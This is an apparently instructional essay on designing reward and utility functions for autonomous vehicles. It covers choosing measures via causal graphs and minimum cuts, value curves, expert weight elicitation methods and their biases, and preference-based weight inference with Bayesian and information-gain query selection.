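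A penalty on peak acceleration would treat the hard braking needed to save the woman killed by Uber's self-driving car as a serious fault. The car could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber's software limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a hazard required more, the software suppressed braking for one second, and if the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision, it only slowed the car gradually. Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The crash had other causes, including software that never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and the limits were design rules rather than terms in a reward function. But they show that smooth driving and avoiding collisions can require opposite actions when a crash is imminent.

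A better set of measures would record contact with a person directly, along with the speed of impact. Peak acceleration can stay as a measure of passenger discomfort, with a weight small enough that avoiding contact always outweighs the discomfort of an emergency stop.

### Choosing the cheapest set of measures

Experts tend to want many measures. Langhans and Lienert (2016), in *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, interviewed five river ecologists and a hydraulic engineer about how to judge a river restoration, and each wanted between 37 and 61 measures. Lists this long work poorly in a learning system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many reward terms make tuning harder, create conflicting signals and obscure the main task.

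Shi and Knox's second step shortens the list of measures by using the causal links between them. The analyst draws a graph with an arrow from each measure to the measures it affects, gives every measure a cost, and marks the ones that the reward function must account for. A measure is *covered* if the analyst selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The analyst then selects measures so that every marked measure is covered at the lowest total cost.

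The following graph for overtaking a cyclist is invented, with costs in days of work.

| Measure | Cost | Causes in the graph | Must be covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap to the cyclist | 3 | None | No |
| Speed while passing | 3 | None | No |
| Peak jerk | 2 | None | No |
| Seconds spent waiting | 1 | None | Yes |
| Cyclist's rating of how threatening the pass felt | 5 | Gap, speed | Yes |
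| Passenger's rating of discomfort | 4 | Speed, jerk | Yes |

Waiting has no causes in the graph, so the analyst has to select it, at a cost of 1. The cyclist's rating costs 5 by itself, or 6 through gap and speed. The passenger's rating costs 4 by itself, or 5 through speed and jerk. Because speed helps to cover both ratings, the lowest-cost choice is to replace both with gap, speed and jerk, which together cost 8 and bring the total with waiting to 9. Considering each rating separately would lead the analyst to keep both, for a total of 10. Replacing only one would bring the total to 11.

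Larger graphs need an algorithm, and Shi and Knox use one called *minimum cut*. Each measure is like a pipe whose capacity equals the measure's cost. Water enters at the measures without causes, follows the arrows and drains out at the required measures, which are the ones that must be covered. Selecting a measure closes its pipe. If a route stays open, its first measure is uncovered because it is unselected and has no causes. Every later measure on the route, including the required one at the end, is uncovered because it is unselected and has an uncovered cause. Closing every route covers all the required measures. The cover with the lowest total cost is therefore the set of pipes with the lowest total capacity that stops the water when closed.

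A theorem that Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956 shows that this lowest cost equals the largest possible flow, so the flow can be used to check the answer. In the example, 3 units can flow through gap and 2 through speed to the cyclist's rating, while 1 flows through speed and 2 through jerk to the passenger's rating, and 1 flows through waiting. The total is 9, so no cover can cost less than 9.

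When costs or causes are uncertain, Shi and Knox suggest starting with all the marked measures and replacing expensive ones with cheaper causes until the set fits a budget. This may miss savings when measures share a cause, such as speed here. They prove that the exact method finds the cheapest cover but do not report trying it on a real task.

### When a cause cannot replace its effect

The proof assumes that the graph is right. Suppose the analyst has overlooked how closely the car follows the cyclist before passing. A car that stays a metre behind the back wheel, then passes slowly with plenty of room, does well on gap, speed and jerk but terrifies the cyclist. No measure in the selected set discourages following this closely, and doing so may save time by letting the car use shorter breaks in the traffic.

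If following distance is added to the graph at a cost of 2, covering the cyclist's rating through its causes takes three measures, which raises the cost of that set from 9 to 11. Keeping both ratings still costs 10, so it is now the lowest-cost choice. The cyclist's rating would also have penalised tailgating before anyone thought to add that arrow to the graph. This is the main advantage of measuring an outcome directly, and the costs in the graph don't account for it.

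Shi and Knox's example of a cycle leads to a worse result. They note that trip time and collisions affect each other, but since the graph cannot contain loops, they keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions. If those were the only two measures, selecting trip time alone would cover both, and the resulting reward function would reward the car for arriving sooner without penalizing it for crashing. A realistic graph would include more causes of collisions, but the example shows that a measure's causes can replace it only if they determine it, at least on average, rather than merely affect it.

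Even a complete list of causes may not be enough, because Shi and Knox then combine the selected measures in a weighted sum. Suppose a cyclist rates their fear as 0 for a slow, wide pass, 1 for a slow, tight pass, 1 for a fast, wide pass, and 5 for a fast, tight pass. A weighted sum of gap and speed that matches the first three ratings would score the last pass as 2, less than half the cyclist's rating. The analyst could add a measure that combines gap and speed, or keep the cyclist's rating.

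Measuring causes also conflicts with Knox and colleagues' advice to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them. One published driving reward they reviewed penalises lane changes, presumably because changing lanes is often risky. That penalty would discourage a car from changing lanes to get away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Replacing an outcome with one of its causes can go wrong in the same way.

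An analyst can safely replace an outcome with another measure when arithmetic or physics fixes the relationship between them. For example, energy use can stand in for electricity cost if the price is constant. Otherwise, the analyst should keep the outcome wherever the system can observe it often enough to learn from it. Serious injuries are too rare for that, so training has to rely partly on gaps, speeds and following distances. The analyst can still count injuries and near misses when evaluating the trained system.

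### The value curve of a measure

A measure records how much of something there is, but the benefit of one more unit may depend on how much there is already. A *value curve* converts each level of a measure into a value between 0 for the worst level and 1 for the best. If v₁ is the curve for measure x₁, the utility function becomes:

G(τ) = w₁v₁(x₁(τ)) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ(τ))

A *linear* curve gives every unit the same value, which suits small sums of money. A *saturating* curve rises steeply and then flattens. An extra 30 centimetres of gap may matter a great deal to a cyclist when the gap is small, but hardly at all when it is already two metres. A *threshold* curve jumps at one level. For a passenger with a train to catch, arriving one minute late is no better than arriving five minutes late.

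Langhans and Lienert's fish expert gave an example of saturation. For a river fish called the nase, the expert valued going from none to 300 adults as much as going from 300 to 2,000, because a population needs a few individuals to survive. The value of 300 fish was therefore 0.5, while a straight line would have made it 0.15. Only 19 per cent of the 74 continuous curves from the six experts were linear. Langhans and Lienert cite two other studies, on water infrastructure and hospital wastewater, in which the figures were similarly low, at 14 and 22.5 per cent.

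They also report that assuming straight lines in those two studies would have barely changed most rankings of the options. This is a fair argument for using straight lines when people are choosing from a short list. It is weaker for a learning system, which searches through a huge number of behaviours and can find the ones where the straight line is most wrong. If the value of the gap between a car and a cyclist is assumed to rise in a straight line, the car might wait another minute to pass at three metres instead of two, although no cyclist would care about the extra metre.

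### Finding the curve by midpoints

Analysts usually ask for a curve using the *bisection method*. They fix the worst and best levels, then look for the level halfway between them in value. The following invented interview uses the method for the gap to a cyclist, from 80 to 200 centimetres.

1. The analyst holds everything else about the pass constant and asks which is the bigger improvement, from 80 to 140 centimetres or from 140 to 200. The driver chooses the former, so the midpoint is below 140.
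2. The analyst tries 110. The driver now prefers the improvement from 110 to 200, so the midpoint is above 110.
3. At 120 she cannot choose. A gap of 120 centimetres has a value of 0.5.
4. The same questions between 80 and 120 give 95 centimetres a value of 0.25, and between 120 and 200 they give 150 centimetres a value of 0.75.
5. As a check, the analyst asks her to compare going from 95 to 120 with going from 120 to 150. Each should be worth a quarter of the scale. If she clearly prefers one, the analyst goes back over the earlier answers.

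The end points need care. Some of the river experts struggled to picture the best possible state, so Langhans and Lienert defined it as the best that restoration could achieve given the existing towns, roads and farms. For a machine, the worst level matters more. If the curve stays at 0 below 80 centimetres, a gap of 20 centimetres scores the same as one of 80, so a system that is already too close doesn't score any better as it starts to move away. The analyst should extend the curve downwards, below 0 if necessary, to cover anything the system might do in training.

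Five of the six river experts insisted on drawing their curves instead of answering midpoint questions. Langhans and Lienert let them, then used midpoint questions to check the drawings. Many but not all of the curves passed this check, even though the experts were scientists used to reading graphs. Gillett, Mahar and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and validating a multi-criteria decision analytic tool*, used a quicker midpoint method to value cancer trials. They gave six people a simple practice example, asked each for one midpoint per measure, and showed the answers on a graph as they came in. They then averaged the midpoints and joined the worst level, the average midpoint and the best level with two straight lines, a shape they call a "bent stick".

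For the nase, two straight lines joined at the midpoint would give 150 fish a value of 0.25 and 1,150 fish a value of 0.75. One midpoint is often enough to describe a saturating curve, but it would make a threshold look like a gradual change. So the analyst should first ask whether the outcome suddenly becomes acceptable or unacceptable at any level.

Midpoint questions compare outcomes that are sure to happen, whereas a policy's score is an average over uncertain ones. An expert may value a gap of 120 centimetres exactly halfway between gaps of 80 and 200, and still prefer it to a coin toss between those two. Langhans and Lienert asked three of their experts about such gambles on the state of the whole river, and none was neutral about risk throughout. One was willing to take a chance with a river in middling condition, but not with one in good condition or with one in poor condition, because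 in the poor river he wanted to protect what was left. Where an expert's answers about gambles differ from the midpoint curve, the utility function should follow the gambles, since the system will be choosing between risks. Questions about gambles are harder to answer, so it makes sense to reserve them for measures where a bad outcome would be serious.

Curves also complicate training. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a passenger minds delay only once it exceeds ten minutes in total. Two six-minute waits are each harmless but together exceed that limit, so a reward based on each wait separately would not penalize them. The designer can solve this by including the delay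 so far in the situation the system observes, and penalizing each further minute once the total passes ten.

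## Asking experts directly for weights

Once each measure has a value curve, a weighted sum needs only its weights. Because every curve runs from 0 to 1, a measure's weight is the value of moving from its worst level to its best. An expert can't judge that value without knowing both levels. Most experts will answer if asked directly, "How important is safety compared with time?", but the answer can't serve as a weight because the question doesn't specify those levels.

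### How a weight depends on the range

In the midpoint interview, the driver's curve for the gap to a cyclist had a value of 0 at 80 centimetres, 0.5 at 120, 0.75 at 150 and 1 at 200. Suppose widening the gap from 80 to 200 centimetres is worth twice as much to her as cutting the wait from 60 seconds to none, and every second of waiting matters equally to her. Widening the gap from 120 to 150 centimetres raises its value by 0.25. Since the gap counts double, that is worth half of the 60-second waiting range, so the car should wait up to 30 seconds for the wider gap.

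Suppose the designers forbid the car to pass closer than 120 centimetres, and the analyst redraws the curve to run from 0 at 120 to 1 at 200. The new range covers half the value of the old one, so the weight on the gap must halve, which makes it equal to the weight on waiting. Widening the gap from 120 to 150 gains half the value of the new curve and still justifies waiting 30 seconds. If the analyst forgets to change the weight, the same widening justifies waiting 60 seconds, although the driver's preferences haven't changed.

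If the value curve is straight, the analyst multiplies the old weight by the ratio of the new range's length to the old one's, as Monat (2009) explains in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. If the curve is bent, the analyst multiplies instead by the fraction of the old range's value that the new range covers. Here that fraction is one half, although the new range is two thirds as long as the old one. The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

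### Swing weighting

In *swing weighting*, the question to the expert includes the ends of each measure's range. The invented example below adds a third measure, peak jerk, to represent passenger discomfort.

1. The analyst describes the worst pass on every measure: a gap of 80 centimetres, a wait of 60 seconds and a peak jerk of 5 m/s³.
2. The driver may move one measure to its best level. She widens the gap to 200 centimetres, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points.
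3. She would next cut the wait to nothing. Asked what that swing is worth if the first is worth 100, she says 50.
4. Lowering the jerk from 5 to 1 m/s³ gets 20 points.
5. The analyst divides each score by the total of 170, which gives weights of 0.59 for the gap, 0.29 for waiting and 0.12 for jerk.

A jerk value in m/s³ means little to most drivers, so the analyst should let the driver feel both levels in a car before she scores them.

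*Trade-off weighting* gives the same weights without asking for points, and can be used to check them. The analyst describes a pass with an 80-centimetre gap and no waiting, then asks the expert what gap would make a pass after a 60-second wait just as good. If she says 120 centimetres, which has a value of 0.5, the waiting swing is worth half the gap swing, which matches her earlier answer.

### The analytic hierarchy process

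In the *analytic hierarchy process*, the expert gives ratios by comparing the measures two at a time on a scale where 1 means equal importance, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. Three measures need three comparisons and ten need 45. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1987) usually words the question as which of two elements is more important and by how much. That wording doesn't mention the measures' ranges, so an analyst who wants weights for a utility function should ask about swings across those ranges instead.

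Suppose the driver says that the gap swing counts 3 times as much as the waiting swing, the waiting swing 3 times as much as the jerk swing, and the gap swing 5 times as much as the jerk swing. The other entries in the table are reciprocals.

| | Gap | Waiting | Jerk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Waiting | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Jerk | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

Her answers don't quite agree, because 3 times 3 is 9 and she said 5. The method uses the *principal eigenvector*, the column of weights that keeps its proportions when the analyst multiplies the table by it. With three measures, the analyst can find it more quickly by multiplying the entries in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each cube root by their total. The cube roots are 2.47, 1 and 0.41, which give the weights above.

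Multiplying the table by the weights enlarges them all by the same factor, the *largest eigenvalue* λ. Write a₁₂ for the ratio of the first measure to the second, and so on. For three measures, Tummala and Wan, in *On the Sampling Distribution of the Random Consistency Index*, give the formula

λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t = ∛(a₁₂ · a₂₃ / a₁₃)

Perfectly consistent answers make t equal to 1 and λ equal to 3, and any disagreement makes λ larger. The *consistency ratio* for n measures compares the excess with what random answers would produce:

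CR = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

RI is the average of the bracketed term over random tables, which Saaty estimated by simulation to be 0.58 for three measures. For the driver's ratios of 3, 3 and 5, t is the cube root of 1.8, or about 1.216, so λ is 3.039 and the consistency ratio is about 0.03. Saaty advises rechecking the answers when the consistency ratio is appreciably above 0.10.

If she had answered 3, 3 and 1/3, she would have ranked the gap above waiting, waiting above jerk, and jerk above the gap. Then t is 3, λ is 4.33 and the ratio is about 1.15, which is worse than the average random table. The arithmetic still produces weights of one third each, so the analyst has to check the ratio before using them. The value of RI matters much less. Tummala and Wan cite a calculation over all 4,913 possible tables that puts it at 0.52, which only changes the two ratios to 0.04 and 1.28.

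A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. A high ratio can also come from the limits of the scale. An expert who thinks the gap counts 9 times as much as waiting, and waiting 9 times as much as jerk, would need to answer 81 when comparing the gap with jerk. The scale stops at 9, and answering 9 produces a consistency ratio of 0.48 although she has not contradicted herself. Saaty deals with this by grouping elements of similar size, but an objective for a car must at some point weigh collisions against comfort, which differ greatly in importance.

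### The standard gamble

In the *standard gamble*, the analyst asks the expert to choose between a middling result for certain and a gamble between the best and worst results, and changes the odds until the expert has no preference. The analyst assigns the best result a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the expert has no preference when the chance of the best result is p, the certain result has a utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

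To find the weight of the gap, the analyst asks the driver to choose between a sure pass and a gamble. The sure pass has a 200-centimetre gap, a 60-second wait and a jerk of 5 m/s³. The gamble gives her the best level on all three measures with probability p, and otherwise the worst on all three. If she cannot choose between them when p is 0.6, the weight of the gap is 0.6. Asking the same question about waiting and jerk might give weights of 0.3 and 0.1.

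These weights add up to 1, as they must if a weighted sum fits her preferences, because the best pass scores the sum of the weights. A total of 1.4 would mean that the questions had confused her or that a weighted sum doesn't fit her preferences. The other procedures force the weights to add up to 1, so they can't reveal either problem.

Gambles also capture the attitude to risk that midpoint questions miss. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, notes that they can determine the exact ratio between two utilities, but that they take more mental effort and probably produce noisier answers. They are least reliable for the gravest outcomes. If the worst pass kills the cyclist, the driver might accept the gamble only if the probability of avoiding that outcome is something like 0.999999. Few people have a feel for how that differs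 from 0.9999, which makes a death a hundred times more likely.

### When a weighted sum is justified

A weighted sum requires *preferential independence*, which means that how the expert trades some measures against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest. Passing speed breaks this condition. At 30 km/h, a driver might rather pass at once with a gap of 120 centimetres than wait 20 seconds for a gap of 150, but at 80 km/h she might rather wait. No weights can reproduce both preferences, because in a weighted sum speed adds the same amount to both options and can't change which one scores higher.

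Swing weighting also requires that the value of moving from one level of a measure to another not depend on the levels of the other measures. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) calls this condition difference independence. The ratings from the cyclist who scored their fear of four passes did not meet it, because a wider gap reduced their fear by 1 point when the car was slow and by 4 points when it was fast.

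A weighted sum must meet a stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose half of one policy's trips are quick and smooth and the other half are slow and rough, while half of another policy's trips are quick and rough and the other half are slow and smooth. Any weighted sum of time and smoothness gives the two policies the same average. A passenger who especially dislikes trips that are both slow and rough will prefer the second policy, and representing that preference requires a utility function with an extra term for the combination of time and smoothness.

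Sun and colleagues checked for such interactions after a participant judged two options equal. They changed the remaining measure from worst to best in both options and asked the participant whether the two were still equal. If not, the analyst can combine the measures that interact, as with gap and speed.

### Weights that ignore the range

People adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes, even when the question mentions the range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking for weights. Monat reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off weights 0.63 to 0.78.

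One explanation is that people already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight the features of apartments and sites for natural gas plants, and concluded that the students imagined plausible ranges and would not change their weights when the options changed slightly. Another explanation is that feelings don't grow with quantity. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, cite experiments in which people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Morton and Fasolo call direct questions about importance "meaningless" and refuse to answer them.

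Monat illustrates the problem with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing among cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst rescales prices so that this $200 range covers the whole scoring scale but doesn't change the weight, the cheapest car scores 7 overall and the most expensive scores 3, even though the most expensive car is better on everything else. Monat calculates that the weight on price should have fallen to 0.18, which makes the most expensive car the clear winner.

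Unlike most analysts, Monat would keep questions about importance and fix the scale instead. For price, the scale would run from a price the buyer thinks terrible to one the buyer thinks excellent, whatever is on offer. In his experiment, 42 students and staff used both methods to compare similar cars. With swing weights, 14 per cent ranked the cheapest car above one that cost $100 more and was as good or better in every other way. With fixed scales and importance weights, nobody did, and two thirds of the participants preferred that method. Monat chose cases where swing weighting was likely to fail, and the "right" answer rested on his view that $100 is too little to matter. Even so, wide, fixed ranges suit a learning system, and the analyst can use them while still asking about swings.

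### Splitting a measure and choosing where to start

People tend to give an objective more weight when the analyst describes it in more detail. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives described by three to six attributes. The more detailed objectives received significantly more weight under several methods. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

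*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. If the cyclist's safety has three measures (gap, speed and following distance) and the passenger's time has one, safety would start with three quarters of the total weight, compared with half if each had one measure.

The effect is less certain for any one expert. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over large groups cannot show how individuals behave. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports that splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it, so a standard correction could make an individual expert's weights worse. It is safer to ask twice, once about whole objectives and once about the separate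 measures, and to discuss any difference with the expert.

The starting number also affects the weights. Rezaei and colleagues (2022) asked 146 students in Tehran to weight the features of city transport using both swing weighting, which starts at 100 for the most important feature, and SMART, which starts at 10 for the least important. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important features both times, the top feature had on average 2.8 times the weight of the bottom one with swing weighting and 6.2 times with SMART. People had stayed close to whichever number they started from. In an earlier experiment with a known right answer, Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, found that both methods gave too much weight to small items and too little to large ones. Participants in that experiment estimated quantities,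 not preferences, but the result suggests that swing weights are too even.

Trade-off weighting has a similar weakness, because the weights depend on which attributes people adjust. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent, commute and distance to the shops. The middle attribute received an average weight of 0.27 when people adjusted their most important attribute to match the others, and 0.33 when they adjusted the others to match the least important one. For one participant, the two answers differed by 0.66. Sun and colleagues recommend combining both sets of answers. The combined weights fell mostly between the two, but the true weights are unknown, so nobody can say whether the combined weights were closer to them.

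### When to ask for weights directly

Direct weighting works best with a handful of measures in units the expert uses at work. It takes a few questions and needs no simulator or recorded runs, so an analyst can do it before the system exists. It can also cover outcomes too rare to appear in a sample of runs. Because the expert states each trade-off, a regulator or a cyclists' group can read and object to it. *Elicitation* (2018), a handbook edited by Luis Dias, Alec Morton and John Quigley, is a good starting point for planning such interviews.

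Inference from comparisons is the better choice when there are many measures, when the expert doesn't understand their units, or when the expert can recognise good behaviour but not assign weights to its parts. It also helps when small changes in the weights have large effects. In Lepird's work on aircraft collision warnings, preventing collisions clearly mattered more than preventing false alarms, but many ratios between the two seemed reasonable, and different ratios could lead to drastically different systems.

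An analyst can find out with little effort which situation applies by having the expert score once from the top and once from the bottom, then optimising the behaviour under each set of weights. If the expert is content with both results, the stated weights are good enough. If one result is clearly worse, her choice between them serves as the first comparison for inferring better weights.

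## Inferring weights from comparisons between behaviours

Each comparison an expert makes rules out some sets of weights or makes them less likely, and after enough comparisons the sets that remain plausible are nearly the same. This takes more questions than swing weighting, but the expert never has to think about a weight or a range.

### What one answer reveals

If the utility function is a weighted sum and the expert prefers behaviour x to behaviour y, then x must score higher than y:

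w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values of x on each measure, read off the value curves. The weights that would give x and y the same score lie on a plane through the origin, and the expert's weights must lie on one side of it. Comparisons determine only the ratios between weights, because doubling every weight would not change any answer.

With two measures, a single angle θ describes those proportions. The weight on the gap to the cyclist is cos θ, and the weight on waiting is sin θ. At 0° only the gap matters, at 45° the two swings count equally, and at 90° only waiting matters.

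The driver from the swing-weighting interview would wait up to 30 seconds to pass at 150 centimetres instead of 120. Suppose the analyst doesn't know this and asks whether she would wait T seconds for the wider gap. The wider gap increases value by 0.25 and the wait reduces value by T/60, so she says yes when 0.25 cos θ > (T/60) sin θ, or tan θ < 15/T. The analyst chooses each T so that her answer rules out half of the remaining angles.

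| Question | Wait offered (seconds) | Her answer | Angles left (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | Yes | 0 to 45 |
| 2 | 36.2 | No | 22.5 to 45 |
| 3 | 22.4 | Yes | 22.5 to 33.75 |
| 4 | 28.1 | Yes | 22.5 to 28.13 |
| 5 | 31.7 | No | 25.31 to 28.13 |
| 6 | 29.8 | Yes | 25.31 to 26.72 |
| 7 | 30.7 | No | 26.02 to 26.72 |

Seven answers narrow the range of possible angles from 90 degrees to about 0.7, and that range contains her true angle of 26.57 degrees. But no real driver could answer the last few questions reliably. With only two measures, it would also be quicker to ask her how long she would wait.

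### Linear programming

Real answers sometimes contradict one another, and then no weights satisfy them all. The UTASTAR algorithm, which Lepird calls very widely used, deals with this through *slack variables*, which are corrections to the scores. Each behaviour x has a correction σ⁺(x) that raises its score and a correction σ⁻(x) that lowers it. If the expert prefers x to y, the corrected scores must agree:

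G(x) + σ⁺(x) − σ⁻(x) > G(y) + σ⁺(y) − σ⁻(y)

If she sees no difference, the corrected scores must differ by no more than a small amount. The computer then looks for the weights that need the smallest total correction. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

UTASTAR can also learn the value curves. It then estimates how much the value increases between neighbouring observed levels of each measure, and joins the values at those levels with straight lines. The curve is undefined outside the observed range, and an optimiser will probably reach levels outside that range.

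Another weakness is that many sets of weights can need no correction. After the driver's first answer, every angle from 0 to 45 degrees fits perfectly. Linear programming solvers typically return a corner of the region that fits, so the estimate would be 0 or 45 degrees, although an angle in the middle would be a safer guess. The estimate also doesn't change until an answer contradicts it, and in an example that Lepird plots, most answers didn't change it.

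### Cutting planes

UTASTAR has no rule for choosing questions. The third step of Shi and Knox's framework provides one by extending the halving procedure to any number of measures. The earlier answers leave a region of possible weights. The analyst finds a central point of that region and constructs two behaviours whose plane passes through it, so either answer removes a substantial part of the region.

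Shi and Knox suggest two ways to define the centre. The *analytic centre* is the point that maximises the product of the distances to the region's walls. The *volumetric centre* is the point around which a particular ellipsoid that fits inside the walls has the largest volume. They expect the analytic centre to be good enough in most cases, but prefer the volumetric centre when questions are expensive, such as when a senior pilot has to answer them.

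Both methods need on the order of n log κ questions, where n is the number of measures and κ = nR/ε. R is the radius of the box of weights the analyst starts with, and ε is the error the analyst will accept. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the number of questions grows but doesn't give an exact count. If the factor were 1 and the logarithm base 2, five measures with R = 1 and ε = 0.01 would take about 45 questions. Making ε ten times smaller would add about 17.

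With three or more measures, many planes pass through the centre, and Shi and Knox leave open which one to use. One sensible choice is a plane that compares behaviours differing on only two measures, because such a plane always exists and the expert has only one trade-off to think about.

Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the remaining region never contains a contradiction. But each new question divides only that region, so a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true weights, and no later answer can contradict it. Their argument is mathematical, and they don't test it with people.

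### Bayesian inference and response models

Bayesian methods avoid this problem by assigning a probability to every set of weights and updating it after each answer:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

The response model supplies the middle term. The simplest model assumes that the expert gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If every angle is equally likely at the start, then after the driver's first answer there is a 90 per cent probability that the angle is between 0 and 45 degrees. After her second answer, the probability is 75 per cent for the range from 22.5 to 45 degrees, 17 per cent for angles above 45 and 8 per cent for angles below 22.5. Later answers can correct a mistaken one.

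People make more mistakes when two options are close. The commonest response model, the *logistic* model, allows for this:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(x) − G(y)]))

The expert picks each option 50 per cent of the time when the scores are equal, and picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when they differ by 1 and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. The overall size of the weights is now meaningful because larger weights describe a more reliable expert.

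Lepird uses a *normal* model, in which the expert's weights vary a little from one answer to the next. They follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the expert applies each draw without error. If d is the list of differences between x and y on the measures, then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ(μᵀd / √(dᵀΣd))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every difference makes the expert more reliable in the logistic model but has no effect in the normal model, which therefore treats a barely visible difference like an obvious one if the trade-off is the same. The logistic model seems more realistic for behaviours that look alike.

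The denominator above is a standard deviation. Lepird's thesis defines dᵀΣd as the variance but divides by it without taking the square root. Suppose the driver's mean weights are 2/3 and 1/3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst offers a wait of 22.4 seconds for the wider gap. The correct formula gives an 83 per cent chance that she accepts, while the printed one gives practical certainty. The printed formula also implies that she would become less reliable as the differences between the options grew. The same correction applies to the thesis's rule for "no difference" answers, which should use a band of half a standard deviation, not half a variance.

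Anyone programming from the thesis should also rank the levels in UTASTAR from worst to best and reverse the inequality for strict preferences in its purely linear version. It isn't clear whether the error in the denominator affected only the text or also the program that produced the results.

Lepird's main mathematical result still holds after the correction. If Σ is fixed and the starting probabilities have a suitable shape, such as a normal or exponential distribution, the updated distribution over the mean weights has a single peak. A computer can then find the most probable weights by searching uphill, without getting stuck on a lower peak. It can also draw samples from the distribution to show how uncertain the weights still are. The starting probabilities can include the analyst's guess, so the expert doesn't have to answer questions about what everyone already knows.

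### Choosing the next question

A question teaches nothing if the answer is obvious in advance, as when one pass is better on every measure. Lepird's method measures the remaining uncertainty by *entropy*, which for a set of possibilities with probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. For each available pair, the computer works out the entropy that each answer would leave, averages these figures according to how probable the answers are, and selects the pair with the lowest average. (The thesis prints the probabilities inside the entropy, but they should multiply it.)

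A question that halves the possibilities gives 1 bit of information if the expert never errs, but only 0.53 bits if she errs one time in ten. At that error rate, it would take at least 14 questions to learn as much as from the seven faultless answers.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rearrange the same rule in a way that explains why it favours questions people can answer:

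information gained = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is the entropy. The first term is the analyst's uncertainty about what the expert will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the analyst knew the weights, which comes from the expert's hesitation. The best question is one that the expert can answer confidently but whose answer the analyst can't predict.

An earlier rule, *volume removal*, does not account for the expert's hesitation. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used it to construct driving comparisons in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, where it learned faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions. But Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical behaviours gets the highest possible score under this rule. Each answer to such a pair has a probability of 50 per cent whatever the weights, so either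 answer halves the unscaled probability of every set of weights. This counts as removing half the volume under the rule, although the weights' relative probabilities haven't changed. In practice, the computer usually stops at a pair of behaviours that differ, but people can often hardly tell them apart.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in two simulated tasks with 15 people, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and in a third task with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The information-gain rule uses the response model to estimate which questions are easy, so those estimates will be wrong if the model is wrong. Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping when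 the effort of answering even the best question would outweigh the information gained. To use it, the analyst has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the expert's time.

A simpler rule can also work well. In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) sought the weights that would make simulated air taxis land realistically. Their most successful rule was to pick two sets of weights that were both probable but far apart, compute the best policy for each, and show the resulting landings for comparison. With three unknown weights, the estimates settled after about 40 questions. A computer with known weights gave the answers, so the equivalent expert time, roughly 15 minutes, is an estimate.

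### Lepird's simulation

Lepird compared inference methods on an invented problem where the true weights were known to be 5, −1 and 2. Lepird generated 100 designs with random values between 0 and 1 on three measures, and a simulated expert answered up to 50 comparisons between them. Lepird ran each method 100 times and measured the error as the angle between the estimated and true weights.

- UTASTAR, restricted to straight-line utility, with random questions
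- Bayesian inference with random questions
- Bayesian inference with the current best design always set against its likeliest rival
- Bayesian inference with the entropy rule

When the expert made no mistakes, the entropy rule had the smallest error, followed by Bayesian inference with random questions and then UTASTAR. The rule that compares the best design with its most likely rival had the largest error. It works well for finding the best item in a fixed list, but comparing two mediocre designs can provide more information about the weights.

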